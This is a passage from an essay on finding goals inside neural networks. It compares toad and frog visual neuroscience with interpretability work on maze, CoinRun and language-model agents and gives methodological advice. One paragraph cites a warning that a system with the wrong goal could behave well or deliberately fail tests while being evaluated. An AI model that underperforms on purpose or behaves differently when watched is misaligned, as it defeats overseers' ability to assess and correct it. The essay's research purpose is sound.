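*Neuroscience needs behavior* calls Jonas and Kording's result sobering and uses it to question whether examining the processor is the best way to infer the processes behind behaviour. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like a processor's. If it doesn't, Jonas and Kording asked for a kind of explanation that may not exist for brains. Finding a goal in a network would also require much less than a complete account of how the network computes.

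### How networks differ from brains

Experimenters can run an artificial network on as many inputs as they like and restore it exactly after each ablation. Ewert's group could not undo a lesion, and Wang and Ewert needed a pool of 200 toads to study habituation.

Animals also have advantages for researchers. Ewert's group could average the responses of 18 T5.2 neurons and expect to find the same class of neuron in the next toad. Two networks trained from different random weights may not have matching units, so a researcher who finds a cue detector in one may have to start the search again in the other.

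The toad's visual map also gave researchers a control, because a toad with a small pretectal lesion still responded normally in the unaffected part of its visual field. The maze and Sokoban agents have a similar map, which let researchers edit the activations for a single square. A language model has no such ready-made map of the things it might pursue, so success with these agents is a poor guide to how well the methods will work on language models.

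The most serious difference is that a network may spread one feature over many units and use each unit for several features. In an invented example, unit A adds the signals for a cue and a target, and unit B subtracts the target from the cue:

| What is present | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Target only | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The sum A + B detects the cue, although neither unit does so by itself, and the difference A − B detects the target. Silencing A damages both signals, and reduces both to zero when the cue and target are present together. Subtracting half of A + B from each unit works better, because it removes the cue signal and leaves A − B unchanged. Experimenters can make this edit in an artificial network, but not in an animal with an electrode or a knife. The edit is harder when a network has more features than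 units, because removing one feature will then usually disturb others.

A unit can also seem to represent several features when it represents only one. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about reading goals from a network's internals, gives the hypothetical example of an activation pattern for "horse" that also appears when the network is shown a picture of a cow at night. The pattern might mean "horse or cow at night", or the network might have mistaken the cow for a horse. Correlations alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. The dialogue suggests asking what training optimised the pattern to respond to. In a reply, a reader suggests checking the network's later predictions, since a network that goes on to predict a horse's coat has mistaken the cow for a horse.

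A third possibility is that several seemingly unrelated features are really one. Someone who recorded a toad's T5.2 cell responding to a beetle, a millipede and a piece of cardboard might list three separate features, when a single relation between length and height accounts for all three responses.

### What would count as finding a goal

Even if the methods carry over, they might find a drive tied to a cue rather than a goal. Abel and Ho describe two properties that motivate most formal accounts of goals, though not as strict requirements. Goals direct behaviour towards whatever makes success more likely, and they combine with each other and with knowledge.

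Their example of combination is a rat that sometimes wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and at other times the large cheese and a small pink one. If the rat had both goals at once and averaged its two usual routes, it might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. If it combined the goals before planning a route, it would collect all three. Researchers could test which of these a network does by giving it two familiar goals together.

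The toad does poorly by this standard because its hunting sequence can run to the end without any prey present, and even its detours around a fence may not require a plan. The animal work is therefore better evidence that researchers can locate drives than that they can locate goals.

Abel and Ho also separate a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists separate syntax from semantics. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the form is a set of numbers, and the meaning, on their account, is how those numbers rank possible ways of behaving.

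Different numbers can express the same preferences. Suppose one agent values a coin at 10, the end wall at 4 and getting nothing at 0, while another values them at 35, 17 and 5, which are the first agent's values multiplied by 3, plus 5. Both agents prefer the coin to the wall, and both prefer an even chance of the coin or nothing to the wall for certain (5 against 4 for the first, 20 against 17 for the second). Researchers therefore shouldn't expect to find any particular number inside a network whose goal is to get coins.

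Even the pattern of rewards over time can vary. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and adds the aim of beating yesterday's time. If improvement earns credit and getting slower goes unpenalized, the best strategy is to slow down and improve repeatedly. An equal penalty for getting slower cancels that gain, so the original goal again determines the best behaviour. Likewise, a signal that rises as an agent approaches a coin might be an intermediate reward rather than the agent's final goal.

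### Separate the cue from the target before looking inside

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, so a unit that responds to the coin and one that responds to the end would be active at almost the same times. No analysis of those activations could reliably tell the two units apart. Moving the coin elsewhere would make them respond at different times, so researchers should find situations like this before they start to interpret the network's internals.

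Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, describes the experiments on the frog's eye similarly. The experimenter finds a stimulus that strongly excites a fibre, then keeps the feature that seems to matter and varies the rest of the stimulus.

Unlike a toad, a language model might behave differently when it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goal could behave well, or fail a test on purpose, if doing so served that goal. They also say that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions that language models are unlikely to meet, such as that the agent pursues its goal perfectly.

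This is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, but it does not justify skipping the behavioural tests. Even researchers who look only at the model's activations need inputs that separate the cue from the target.

### Test a match where it could fail

In the 1978 comparison by Ewert's group, all six classes of cell had the same correlation score for worms, even though they responded differently to a worm's length. Only the antiworm scores distinguished the classes. Dehghani makes the same point about models of a neuron: many models can predict the same best stimulus but different responses to other stimuli. Researchers who label a network's feature by the inputs that activate it most should therefore also look at similar inputs that leave it inactive.

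Text, though, can vary in far more ways than stripes can. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations, which researchers can feasibly test on a network, but twenty give more than a million. Researchers also cannot vary a property they have not thought of. One maze agent, for example, turned out to follow colour more than shape.

A test only has to include cases where the proposed explanations disagree. A single level with the coin on the left can distinguish "coin" from "right-hand end". Such a test cannot rule out an explanation that nobody has proposed, so a feature's label should stay provisional even if the feature passes.

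### Look for what restrains the drive

In toads, the tectum can drive hunting, but the pretectum limits it. Removing a component like the pretectum from a network would make the network pursue its goal more, so a researcher who looks only for components whose removal weakens pursuit would miss it.

A network may not separate the signals that promote an action from those that restrain it. In the 1943 model of nerve cells by McCulloch and Pitts, who later worked on the frog's eye, any active inhibitory input stops a unit from firing. Dehghani contrasts this with the weighted sums of later models, where a negative weight only lowers the total, so enough excitation can outweigh it. A single unit in such a network can also encourage one action while discouraging another.

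Researchers can still test for restraint without assuming that it has its own location. The language model did not collect the useless key in 83 per cent of runs. If a pattern of activation suppresses key collection, removing it should make the model collect the key more often while still reaching the goal. Removing random patterns of similar size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. If the model also starts to wander or walk into walls, the damage is probably too general to be evidence of restraint.

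### Keep looking after finding the cue

Although T5.2 cells are tuned to shape, the toad might still represent food in other cells, such as those that respond to taste or swallowing. The stripe experiments did not examine those cells. A language model is even more likely to represent both the cue and the target, because its instructions can name the target. In the grid experiments, a probe could usually find the goal's approximate location, yet the same model tended to collect useless keys.

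Researchers may also fail to find a representation because of the method they use. Dehghani simulated a neuron that responds equally to a pattern and to its exact opposite, and showed it 120,000 random stimuli. When the stimuli that made it fire were averaged, the opposites cancelled. The average had a correlation of only 0.061 with the true pattern, which made a highly selective neuron look unselective. A method that measured how those stimuli varied recovered the pattern with a correlation of 0.989.

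Finding information about the target isn't enough either. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. They point out that signals leaving the retina contain information about an object's identity, but in a form that needs further processing. A powerful enough decoder might therefore identify a beetle from activity in a frog's optic nerve, even if the frog itself never does.

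The claim that the target might be represented somewhere else can excuse any negative result, so it is worth considering only if it predicts something about behaviour. To test it, researchers could tell the language model that a different symbol now marks the goal, and put a useless key near the route. If the model uses a representation of the goal that can combine with new information, it should head for the new symbol without further training, even if the key still attracts it. If it keeps heading for the old symbol despite evidence that it understood the change, there is little reason to think a hidden representation of the goal is guiding it.
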